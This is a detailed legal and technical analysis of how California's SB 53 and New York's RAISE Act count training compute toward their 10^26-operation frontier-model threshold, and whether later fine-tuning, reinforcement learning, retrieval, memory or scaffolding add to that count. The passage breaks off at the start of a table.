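# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by training compute, and what happens when capability is added later

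## The two laws and the terms needed to read them

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models. Both laws identify those models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to set the numbers inside a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Only a company that trains a model above this threshold has duties under either law. It must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents to the state.

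But training is only one way to make an AI system more capable. Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations, a little under a third of the threshold. Months later, it gives the model notes that persist between sessions, a search engine and a place to run code. The system now does about as well on customers' tasks as a model trained with several times the compute. Does either law apply?

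The company has done no further training, yet it sells a product that performs like the models legislators had in mind. Whether the laws apply depends on what their definitions count. Finding the right definitions takes some care because New York has enacted two different sets.

### From SB 1047 to the present texts

Both laws descend from SB 1047, a California bill that passed both chambers of the legislature in 2024 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then turned to outside experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices but must disclose what they do, and the public and the state have some means of checking. State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed that advice. Future of Privacy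 Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would then rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill put broad obligations on large models without being specific enough. Lawmakers rewrote it through a "chapter amendment", a New York device for changing a bill the governor has already signed. They introduced the amendment, Senate Bill 8828, on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

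The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the entire 2025 article and replaced it with one whose key definitions match California's nearly word for word. The amendment also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the original signing to 1 January 2027.

Many summaries from before March 2026 are still online, and they describe New York definitions that the state has since discarded. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for instance, gives a definition of a frontier model based partly on a compute cost of more than $100 million, with a separate branch for models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states is also out of date, since it was written while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision.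 Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists what the amendment removed. The easiest signs that a description of the RAISE Act is out of date are a dollar-cost test for models and a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Related law was still changing in late 2026. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a similar law. Congress had several bills before it, but Tam notes in *United States*, a commentary on the emerging rules, that none had become law. Newsom's much tougher recommendations of 18 November, described in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), were only proposals.

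### What changes a model's weights and what leaves them alone

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Both statutes define a "model weight" in roughly this way. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the California text in the online legislation library AGORA, defines it as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs.

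A language model starts training with roughly random weights. A program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number performed. Engineers often write FLOP for one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point.

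A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. On that rule, a model with 300 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs

6 × (3×10^11) × (1.7×10^13) ≈ 3×10^25 operations,

which is the model in the example above.

Developers usually train the model further after this stage. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as medical questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Both methods change the model's weights.

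Inference is the ordinary use of a finished model. Someone types a question, and the computer runs the model to produce an answer. This doesn't change the weights, no matter how many questions the model answers. The additions in the example all operate during inference.

Retrieval is the simplest of them. Software searches a collection of documents, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input with the user's question. The model can then answer questions about a company's contracts even if they weren't in its training data. Memory works similarly, except that the system writes the records itself. It might save a note that a database needs a certain password format, and read the note back a week later. The note is stored in a file outside the model, so although the system appears to the user to have learned something, it loses the lesson if someone deletes the file.

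Scaffolding is the rest of the software around a model, and it doesn't change the weights either. It may pass the model's requests to a web browser or a code interpreter and return the results, or trim a long conversation to fit in the input. It may also run the model in a loop until some test succeeds, or run many copies at once and choose the best answer.

Scaffolding and training can be hard to separate in practice. For example, a developer may collect transcripts of its scaffolded system solving hard problems and then fine-tune the model on them. Only the fine-tuning is training in the ordinary sense, because the scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights.

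### The definitions in plain words

Both laws build their scope from the same definitions, each resting on the one before it.

- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a general chatbot fits easily. One trained only to predict the shapes of proteins presumably doesn't, however much compute went into it.
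- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a total that includes the developer's later training as well as the original run.
- A *frontier developer* is a person, which includes a company, who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

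Training a model with fewer than 10^26 operations does not make a company a frontier developer under either law, whatever its revenue. A retailer with $50 billion in sales is therefore outside both laws if its only model is an in-house one below that threshold. A start-up with almost no revenue that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, though not a large one. The revenue test also counts affiliates, which include companies under common control, so a small laboratory in a rich corporate group can't rely on its own low revenue to avoid being classed as large.

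The RAISE Act is further limited to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in its release reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

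In both states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties, so the revenue threshold determines which frontier developers can be penalized. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, and that by outside estimates only a few models exceeded the compute threshold when California enacted the law.

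### Why legislators drew the line at compute

SB 53 does not explicitly defend using training compute to define frontier models when the worry is about what a model can do. However, its findings and its instructions for future revisions make the reasoning fairly easy to reconstruct.

The legislature wanted to reach the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Training compute is a reasonable stand-in for "most advanced" because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The relationship is loose, since better data and methods produce more capability per operation, and two models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal. Still, it has held well enough for companies to spend billions of dollars on larger training runs, expecting better models.

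Another advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how much compute a large model will take before they train it, because they have to reserve chips and budget in advance. Evaluators can test capability only after the model is trained, and the result depends on which tests they choose and how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities.

SB 53 comes closest to stating this reasoning where it tells California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, that a definition will apply. It must also consider how simple that determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are for revising the definitions, so they are indirect evidence of why legislators adopted the first ones. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but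 less well on verification, since outsiders mostly have to infer a company's training compute from clues about its hardware and the length of the run.

The 10^26 figure also had a precedent in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it as a reporting threshold. A crude threshold is easier to accept in a law that mostly requires disclosure than in one that forbids things, because if it covers a harmless model, the result is only some extra paperwork.

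A fixed compute threshold can still cover too many models or too few. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that as computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the threshold, including some that are nowhere near the frontier. A dangerous model could also stay below it. California's legislature anticipated this, and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary. The company in the example belongs in this second category, because its system gained ability from sources that a forecast based on training compute leaves out. Where to draw the boundary is still an open question, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the design choices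 California faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

### Covered models and covered people

Asking whether the law applies combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The second is whether a particular person or company trained such a model or began to.

In the original example, one company did everything, so whether the model is a frontier model bears directly on whether the company is a frontier developer. If the memory store and tools can't turn a model trained with 3×10^25 operations into a frontier model, then that model doesn't make the company a frontier developer. A second company might instead build the same memory store and tools but connect them to a model that a large laboratory trained with 2×10^26 operations. That model was already a frontier model, and the laboratory is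 a frontier developer. The capability of the second company's product doesn't determine whether that company has become one too.

Most businesses that use AI are further from being covered than either of these. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a company subject to the developer requirements. But Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify a frontier model to check whether that work brings them under the New York law.

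## How training compute is counted toward 10^26

To determine whether its model is a frontier model, a developer has to add up the operations used to train it. The rule for this sum is in section 22757.11(i) of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by AGORA, and in section 1420(9) of New York's General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate. The two versions differ only in their cross-references. Both count the operations used in "the original training run". If the developer later changes "a preceding foundation model" through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", the operations used for that work count too.

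### A running total

The Future of Privacy Forum reads California's threshold as cumulative, and no other reading seems plausible. On that reading, a developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 3×10^25 has used 1.2×10^26, which is over the threshold, even if it calls the later training a separate project.

The clause refers to a preceding *foundation* model, not a frontier model, so the starting model can be well below the threshold. Two earlier texts were weaker on this point. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that President Biden's executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its 10^26 threshold. On their reading, SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the threshold. Under either text, a developer might have avoided coverage by keeping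 its first run below the threshold and doing the rest of the training as "fine-tuning".

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended that regulators count only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from broad data. It argued that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. If later training counted, developers would also have to measure again after every round.

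Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it totals more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They based this threshold on their estimate that a model needs about 14.4 percent more training compute to reduce its prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from noise.

California and New York set no such minimum. The extra bookkeeping is probably slight for most developers, and only those already near 10^26 operations need a careful tally. If a company used 3×10^25 operations to train a model, and each round of fine-tuning used 1 percent of that amount, it could fine-tune the model more than 230 times in succession before reaching 10^26.

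The claim that later training is too small to matter has also become less accurate. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If developers keep moving compute from the first run to later stages, a rule that counted only the first run would miss a growing share of the total.

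### Estimating the number of operations

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first works from the model's design. For each token of training data, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. It then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations. Two plus four gives the six operations in the rule of thumb used earlier:

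training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the weights. The formula uses *active* parameters because many large models send each token through only some of their weights, and the idle ones add almost nothing to the cost of that token. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so

inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

The second way uses hardware data. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second, would perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days at 30 percent of peak.

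The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that fraction is 15 to 35 percent for pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference. At 10 percent, the same cluster would need 117 days. Since both laws count operations rather than chip time, a month of reinforcement learning may add much less to the total than a month of pre-training on the same machines.

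Neither statute prescribes a method. The European Union has a similar threshold, at 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) accept both methods. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent and counts every operation equally, whatever numerical precision the chip uses. The state definitions also make no distinction by precision, but they contain no margin of error.

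Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of counting compute wasn't critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far from the 10^26 threshold. But if a developer estimates 8×10^25 for a model and the true figure is 30 percent higher, the model is actually at 1.04×10^26 and the developer has misclassified it.

### A model that crosses the line after release

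Suppose a company trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 3.3×10^13 tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (4×10^11) × (3.3×10^13) ≈ 8×10^25 operations.

The company then uses 1.5×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, counting for now only the operations that adjust the weights. This brings the total to 9.5×10^25, still below the threshold. A few months later, the company does another round with 1×10^25 operations, which raises the total to 1.05×10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. The second round is small compared with the original run and uses only a tenth of the threshold amount.

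A model can also cross the threshold gradually. Suppose the company skips the second round and releases the model at 9.5×10^25 operations, 5×10^24 below the threshold. It then updates the weights every night on new data, using 10^22 operations each time, enough to train on about 4 billion tokens. The total reaches 10^26 after 500 days and exceeds it on day 501, though no single update looks important and customers may notice nothing unusual.

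SB 53 and the RAISE Act count compute from "any subsequent" training, including training after release, so continual training can turn a released model into a frontier model. By contrast, a recital in the EU's AI Act describes cumulative compute in terms of methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment".

Ordinary use has no such effect. If customers put a trillion tokens a day through this model, the second formula gives 8×10^23 operations a day, and the company's computers would perform 10^26 operations in about four months. None of them trains the model, so none of them belongs in the total. (Whether a change that leaves the weights alone can ever be a "material modification" is a separate question.)

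The company may be covered before its model is, because the definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. If the company planned two years of nightly updates from the beginning, it intended to spend 7.3×10^24 operations on them, more than the 5×10^24 it had left below the threshold. It therefore arguably became a frontier developer when it began training, long before the model crossed the threshold on day 501. A company without such a plan would become one only when it crossed the threshold or formed the intention to. Outsiders won't normally see the internal planning documents that would show which case applies.

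The count also depends on whether each update builds on the last. In the example, each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, so the operations accumulate in one model. Suppose instead that a company makes ten separate specialist versions of a base model trained with 9×10^25 operations, using another 2×10^24 operations for each. It has used 1.1×10^26 operations in all, but each version took only 9.2×10^25. Since the definition concerns the compute used to train *a* foundation model, the natural reading is that none of the ten is a frontier model.

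If the company then averages the ten sets of weights into a single model, as developers sometimes do, all the training probably counts toward that model, because it has all gone into one set of weights. The European Commission includes the compute behind every set of weights that a developer merges. The state laws don't mention merging, but the same approach would fit their wording and would put the combined model at 1.1×10^26.

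### Operations the clause leaves uncertain

The examples so far count only operations that adjust weights. Developers also use large amounts of compute on work that helps training without adjusting weights, and the clause doesn't list which of that work counts toward the total. The word "include" gives little guidance, because it introduces what the total must contain without excluding anything else.

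California does not appear to have published guidance on this point. New York's act doesn't settle it either, though it has a section on rulemaking authority. California's legislators removed one possible source of an answer while drafting their law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, reports that they replaced the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

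The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed official treatment of how to count training compute. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines have no legal force in either state, and they interpret a more broadly worded law whose recital expressly mentions synthetic data, but they still show where a regulator might draw the boundaries.

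**Attempts in reinforcement learning.** A model generates attempts at a task before the developer trains it on them. Generating them is inference, which takes two operations per active parameter per token, while training on them takes six. In the example, the company used 1.5×10^25 operations to adjust weights. If it trained on only a quarter of the text the model had generated, generating that text took another 2×10^25 operations. Including these raises the total from 9.5×10^25 to 1.15×10^26, so whether the model qualifies as a frontier model depends on whether they are counted.

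Compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts. The clause covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is part of reinforcement learning as ordinarily described. The European approach supports this reading, since it counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. A developer could argue that the definition concerns compute used to *train* a model, and that a model learns nothing while generating text, but the attempts are generated only for training.

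**Synthetic data.** Developers also use models to write training material, such as worked mathematics problems, for later models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. It does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

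An industry submission on the EU rules, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objected that the compute spent on generating data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. This is a fair complaint about record-keeping, since a company may generate data for one project and use a fraction of it in another two years later. Under the American clauses, the case for counting this compute is also weaker than the case for counting reinforcement learning, because the company may have made the data well before "the original training run" began, perhaps with a different model.

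Developers usually run many small experiments before a large training run, and sometimes abandon a large run altogether. The European Commission doesn't count compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. The wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act seems to lead to the same result, since an abandoned model's operations didn't train the model the developer kept. It's harder to decide what counts when a run goes wrong halfway and engineers restart from a saved copy of the weights. The operations between the save and the restart didn't affect the final weights, but they were arguably still part of the original training run.

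An abandoned run may also make a company a frontier developer. Suppose a company begins a run that it expects to take 2×10^26 operations and gives up at 3×10^25. It never finished a frontier model, but on a literal reading it qualifies because it started training one and intended to pass the threshold.

**A teacher model's compute.** In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and they say a student could be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher. They wanted regulators to account for these savings when applying a threshold.

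Suppose a teacher model took 2×10^26 operations to train and a student distilled from it took 3×10^25. The American clauses don't mention teachers, and New York's lawmakers removed an earlier test for distilled models. The student starts with its own weights, so the teacher's training is hard to count as part of the student's original run or as a later modification of it. The European Commission also excludes the compute used to train a teacher, but under its rule on synthetic data, a developer would still count the operations the teacher used to generate private training data for the student.

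The case is different if the developer makes the smaller model by removing some of the teacher's weights and training the rest. The teacher is then fairly literally a preceding foundation model, so the wording supports adding its 2×10^26 operations to the smaller model's total, at least when one company did all the training.

The Commission excludes compute used to test a finished model or to train separate models used only to score another model's attempts. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act clearly requires different treatment. Counting this compute could still push a model near the threshold past 10^26, so a developer that wants to be safe can include it.

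### Which models exceed 10^26

Developers rarely publish their totals, so most public figures are estimates. Epoch AI maintains the best-known list. The version reviewed here runs to mid-2025 and contains Epoch AI's estimates for models trained with at least 10^25 operations. These are its entries above or fairly near the American line:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
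|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2×10^25 | High precision, but still in training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0×10^25 | Speculative |

Grok 4 came out too late for that list. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations, the largest known total at the time.

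Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. Epoch can use the formulas above when a company has disclosed a model's size and training data, or when the hardware and the length of the training run are known. For many closed models, it has to infer compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then reads off the amount that would normally produce those scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

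Errors of this size can change whether a model near the 10^26 threshold counts as a frontier model. Multiplying the GPT-4.5 estimate by 2.2 gives 1.4×10^26, which would make it one. Epoch's notes for Claude Opus 4 give a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so it could be above or below the threshold. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are "reasoning" models, which do extra inference before answering, and Epoch thought this made their test scores an unreliable guide to their training compute.

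Newer models don't necessarily use more training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total spending on development, including experiments, was probably higher. If both that conclusion and the GPT-4.5 estimate are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, was below the threshold in both laws. Neither is certain enough to rely on, but the newest and most capable model may not be above the threshold.

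Epoch's figures don't exactly match the compute that the statutes count. Its analysis of GPT-5 defines training compute as the compute for the final training run, and its list doesn't give separate entries to later versions built on the same model. A model that Epoch puts at 9×10^25 might have passed 10^26 through updates that no outsider recorded.

The number of models above the 10^26 threshold should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about ten by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers generally haven't published training compute for the leading closed models released in 2026, so outsiders can't check the projection against those models. The new laws may not change this, because each state requires a transparency report that gives a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but doesn't require the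 report to include training compute.

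## Whether retrieval, memory or scaffolding counts as a "material modification"

The company in the earlier example trained a model with 3×10^25 operations, 7×10^25 short of the threshold, and later gave it lasting notes, a search engine and a place to run code. The company made these additions itself, so it is clearly the developer whose modifications the two laws count. If the additions are "other material modifications", the computing behind them goes into the model's total. Otherwise the total stays at 3×10^25, however well the product performs.

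Neither law defines "material modification". A narrow reading covers only changes that a developer makes through training or a similar process, which in practice means changes to the weights. A broad reading covers any important change to the working system, including the software and stored data around the weights. Both are interpretations of the text, not rulings by a court or agency.

### The case for the narrow reading

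The narrow reading starts from the word "trained". In the California text, as AGORA reproduces it, the threshold applies to the computing power with which a foundation model "was trained", and a frontier developer is someone who uses or intends to use that much "to train the frontier model". Connecting a finished model to a search engine isn't training, at least as engineers use the word.

The definition of "model weight" supports the same reading, since the phrase "adjusted through training" suggests that the legislators thought of training as the process that adjusts weights. This support is only indirect, because the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention weights. The act uses the term in its provisions on stolen weights and on security.

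The clause also refers to changes the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". That wording suits a process such as fine-tuning, which starts with one model and ends with another. Adding a memory store doesn't create a new model, because the weights stay the same.

Both laws also mention "other software" separately from the model. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and the text published by the New York State Senate has the same list. If combining a model with software counted as modifying it, the last item would add little. Both laws also exclude from catastrophic risk any harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. To apply that exclusion, a court must decide where the model ends and the other software begins. But lists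 in statutes often overlap (people who copy a model usually mean to use it), so this argument is good but not decisive.

The narrow reading still leaves "other material modifications" with something to cover, which matters because courts try not to treat words in a statute as surplus. Developers change weights in several ways that don't fit comfortably under fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They may resume the original kind of training on a few trillion more tokens of general text, average several sets of weights into one, or remove some weights and train the rest. They may also freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter, to work alongside them. All of these would count under the narrow reading, and some take a lot of compute.

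On this reading, whether a feature's operations count depends on how it works, not what it is called. If a feature sold as "memory" trains a small adapter for each customer, the developer is adjusting weights and the operations count toward that customer's version, but they don't count if the feature works by saving text files.

### The case for the broad reading

The broad reading relies on the definition of "artificial intelligence model", a category that includes foundation models and therefore frontier models. Both states define it as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce outputs. Weights can't do this without software to run them, and an assistant with a search engine and a code interpreter fits the definition at least as well as the weights alone. If the model is the whole system, then adding memory to the system modifies the model.

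The word "system" may mean less than this suggests, because legislators didn't write the definition for SB 53. An early legislative digest of the bill shows that California law already defined "artificial intelligence" in the same words. The drafters apparently reused that definition for "artificial intelligence model". If they had wanted it to cover memory and tools, they would probably have mentioned them. The broad reading also fits poorly with the requirement that a foundation model be "trained on a broad data set", because a tool like a code interpreter isn't trained.

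SB 53's other uses of "modification" give the broad reading better support. When a large frontier developer makes a "material modification" to its safety framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days. The framework is a document, so the phrase isn't inherently tied to weights and seems to mean a change that matters. Where legislators meant changes to weights, they said so, requiring a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased "model weights from unauthorized modification". The counting clause refers instead to modifications to a foundation model.

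Another argument concerns the laws' purpose. Suppose two companies run identical models through the same million practice problems. One uses the attempts for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights, while the other has its model write down a lesson from each problem and saves the notes for later sessions. If the two systems end up equally good at the task, it seems arbitrary to count the first company's compute and ignore the second's.

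A regulator making this argument could cite SB 53's closing provisions, which direct courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. But the act's findings say one of those purposes is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court could follow that direction and still decline to expand the definition.

### A general phrase at the end of a list

Courts often interpret phrases like "other material modifications" using a standard canon called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". Under it, general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific ones before them. An insurance policy on "rings, necklaces and other valuables" probably covers a bracelet but not a racehorse.

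Section 3534 of California's Civil Code states a version of this principle: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." The state's Supreme Court applied it in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), in which would-be tenants argued that a landlord's minimum-income rule violated a civil rights law protecting "all persons". The court concluded from the traits the law listed, such as race, sex and religion, that it protected people on the basis of similar personal characteristics, which did not include income.

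New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reasoned similarly in *State of New York v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1976), which concerned an antitrust law against any anticompetitive "contract, agreement, arrangement or combination". The court held that an "arrangement", like the other terms in the list, requires some commitment between two or more parties, so the law didn't apply to one company's decision to charge its dealers different prices.

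The canon supports the narrow reading of the counting clause but doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to decide what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have in common. A company would say that both train the model and change its weights, while a regulator might say that both are ways a developer improves a finished model, and that adding a memory store is another.

The company's argument seems stronger. The list's purpose is to define an amount of training compute, so the natural common feature of its items is that they are all training. The regulator's category is also so wide that it would include better-written instructions at the start of each conversation, which can noticeably improve a system's work but which hardly anyone would call a modification of the model.

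### The words SB 53 left out

Another argument for the narrow reading relies on SB 1047, the vetoed bill, which defined a post-training modification to include giving a model access to tools or data. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, reproduces draft wording on derivative models that mentions a model "combined with other software". Senator Wiener wrote both bills, so he knew how to refer to tools and software. SB 53's counting clause mentions neither, and on this argument he and his colleagues must have left them out deliberately.

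California courts are wary of such inferences. In *Dyna-Med, Inc. v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987), the state Supreme Court wrote that unpassed bills "have little value" as evidence of legislative intent. Legislators drop wording for many reasons, including to shorten a bill or because they believe the remaining words already cover the point.

Unlike most failed bills, SB 1047 passed both chambers and only the governor stopped it, but this hardly strengthens the inference. In the parts of the veto message reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom's objections don't concern the wording on tools. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

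SB 1047 used its language on tools and software to define derivatives of models that were already covered, not to decide which operations counted toward 10^26. SB 53 dropped the whole category of derivatives, but that wasn't necessarily a choice about how to count compute.

The earlier bill is more useful on "fine-tuning", which SB 53 leaves undefined. According to *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, the term meant "adjusting the model weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data". This is decent evidence of how California legislators understood the term a year before SB 53, although hardly anyone would dispute that fine-tuning changes weights.

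### The clause's path through the legislature

California courts give more weight to words that legislators add to or strike from a bill that becomes law, so SB 53's drafts matter more than SB 1047's. Legislators amended SB 53 on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025, according to the action list on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025).

The counting clause was in the bill by 2 September, as part of the definition of a "large developer". It counted computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications to a preceding foundation model". The bill's successive texts show that the 5 September amendments moved the clause into a new definition of "frontier model" and added the words "the developer applies". Those words concern who makes a modification and don't change which kinds count. Neither version of the clause mentions tools, memory or other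 software, so neither side can cite a deletion as evidence of what the clause covers.

The amendments were extensive enough to send the bill back to committee. At the hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill since the committee's July hearing.

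The published analyses do little to explain why legislators wanted the clause. Its absence from the committee's July summary of the definition of a large developer doesn't show that it was added later, because the committee's September summary of the definitions also omits it, and the clause was certainly in the bill by then.

The analyses fit the narrow reading better. In the Senate floor analysis, Wiener's office described the bill as applying only to companies "that have trained a model" at the threshold. The Assembly committee wrote in its September analysis that future definitions might "go beyond purely quantitative thresholds" and use criteria based on capability, so it presumably took the current definition to be purely quantitative. The committee also knew that tools could make a model more useful, since the same analysis describes AI agents that create files, take actions on the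 web and hand tasks to other agents.

These documents are imprecise in places, and a court should be careful with them. The committee gave DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model. DeepSeek reported that the base model behind R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that comes to about 3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The statement from Wiener's office still refers to the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope, although the 5 September amendments had removed that power.

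Industry groups came closest to addressing this question. In a letter quoted in the Assembly floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that the bill didn't account for outside companies that adapt a model or build on it. They wanted the bill to make clear that the original developer wasn't responsible for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. They were concerned with responsibility for other people's changes, so the letter doesn't help decide whether a developer's own search tool is a modification.

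New York's lawmakers adopted nearly identical wording in 2026. A court there might consult California's drafting history, but nothing obliges it to.

### How many operations the broad reading would add

The narrow reading seems better overall. Even if a court preferred the broad one, the clause would count only "computing for" the modification, not the improvement itself. A search tool that doubles the number of tasks a system can finish would add only the operations used to set it up, which are usually very few.

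Many retrieval systems index their documents in advance. The developer runs every document once through a small model called an encoder, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and software fetches the passages with the closest embeddings.

Suppose the collection holds 10^12 tokens, roughly the contents of ten million books, and the encoder has 10^9 parameters. The inference formula gives

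2 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 2×10^21 operations,

which is one 50,000th of the threshold. The company in the example could rebuild the entire index every day for about 95 years before it used up its remaining 7×10^25 operations.

Scaffolding takes almost no computing if engineers write it by hand. If the model writes its own, the amount depends on how much text it processes to do so. The table gives rough amounts, assuming a model with 4×10^11 active parameters for everything except the index. The token counts are also assumptions, and deliberately generous.

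| Addition | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
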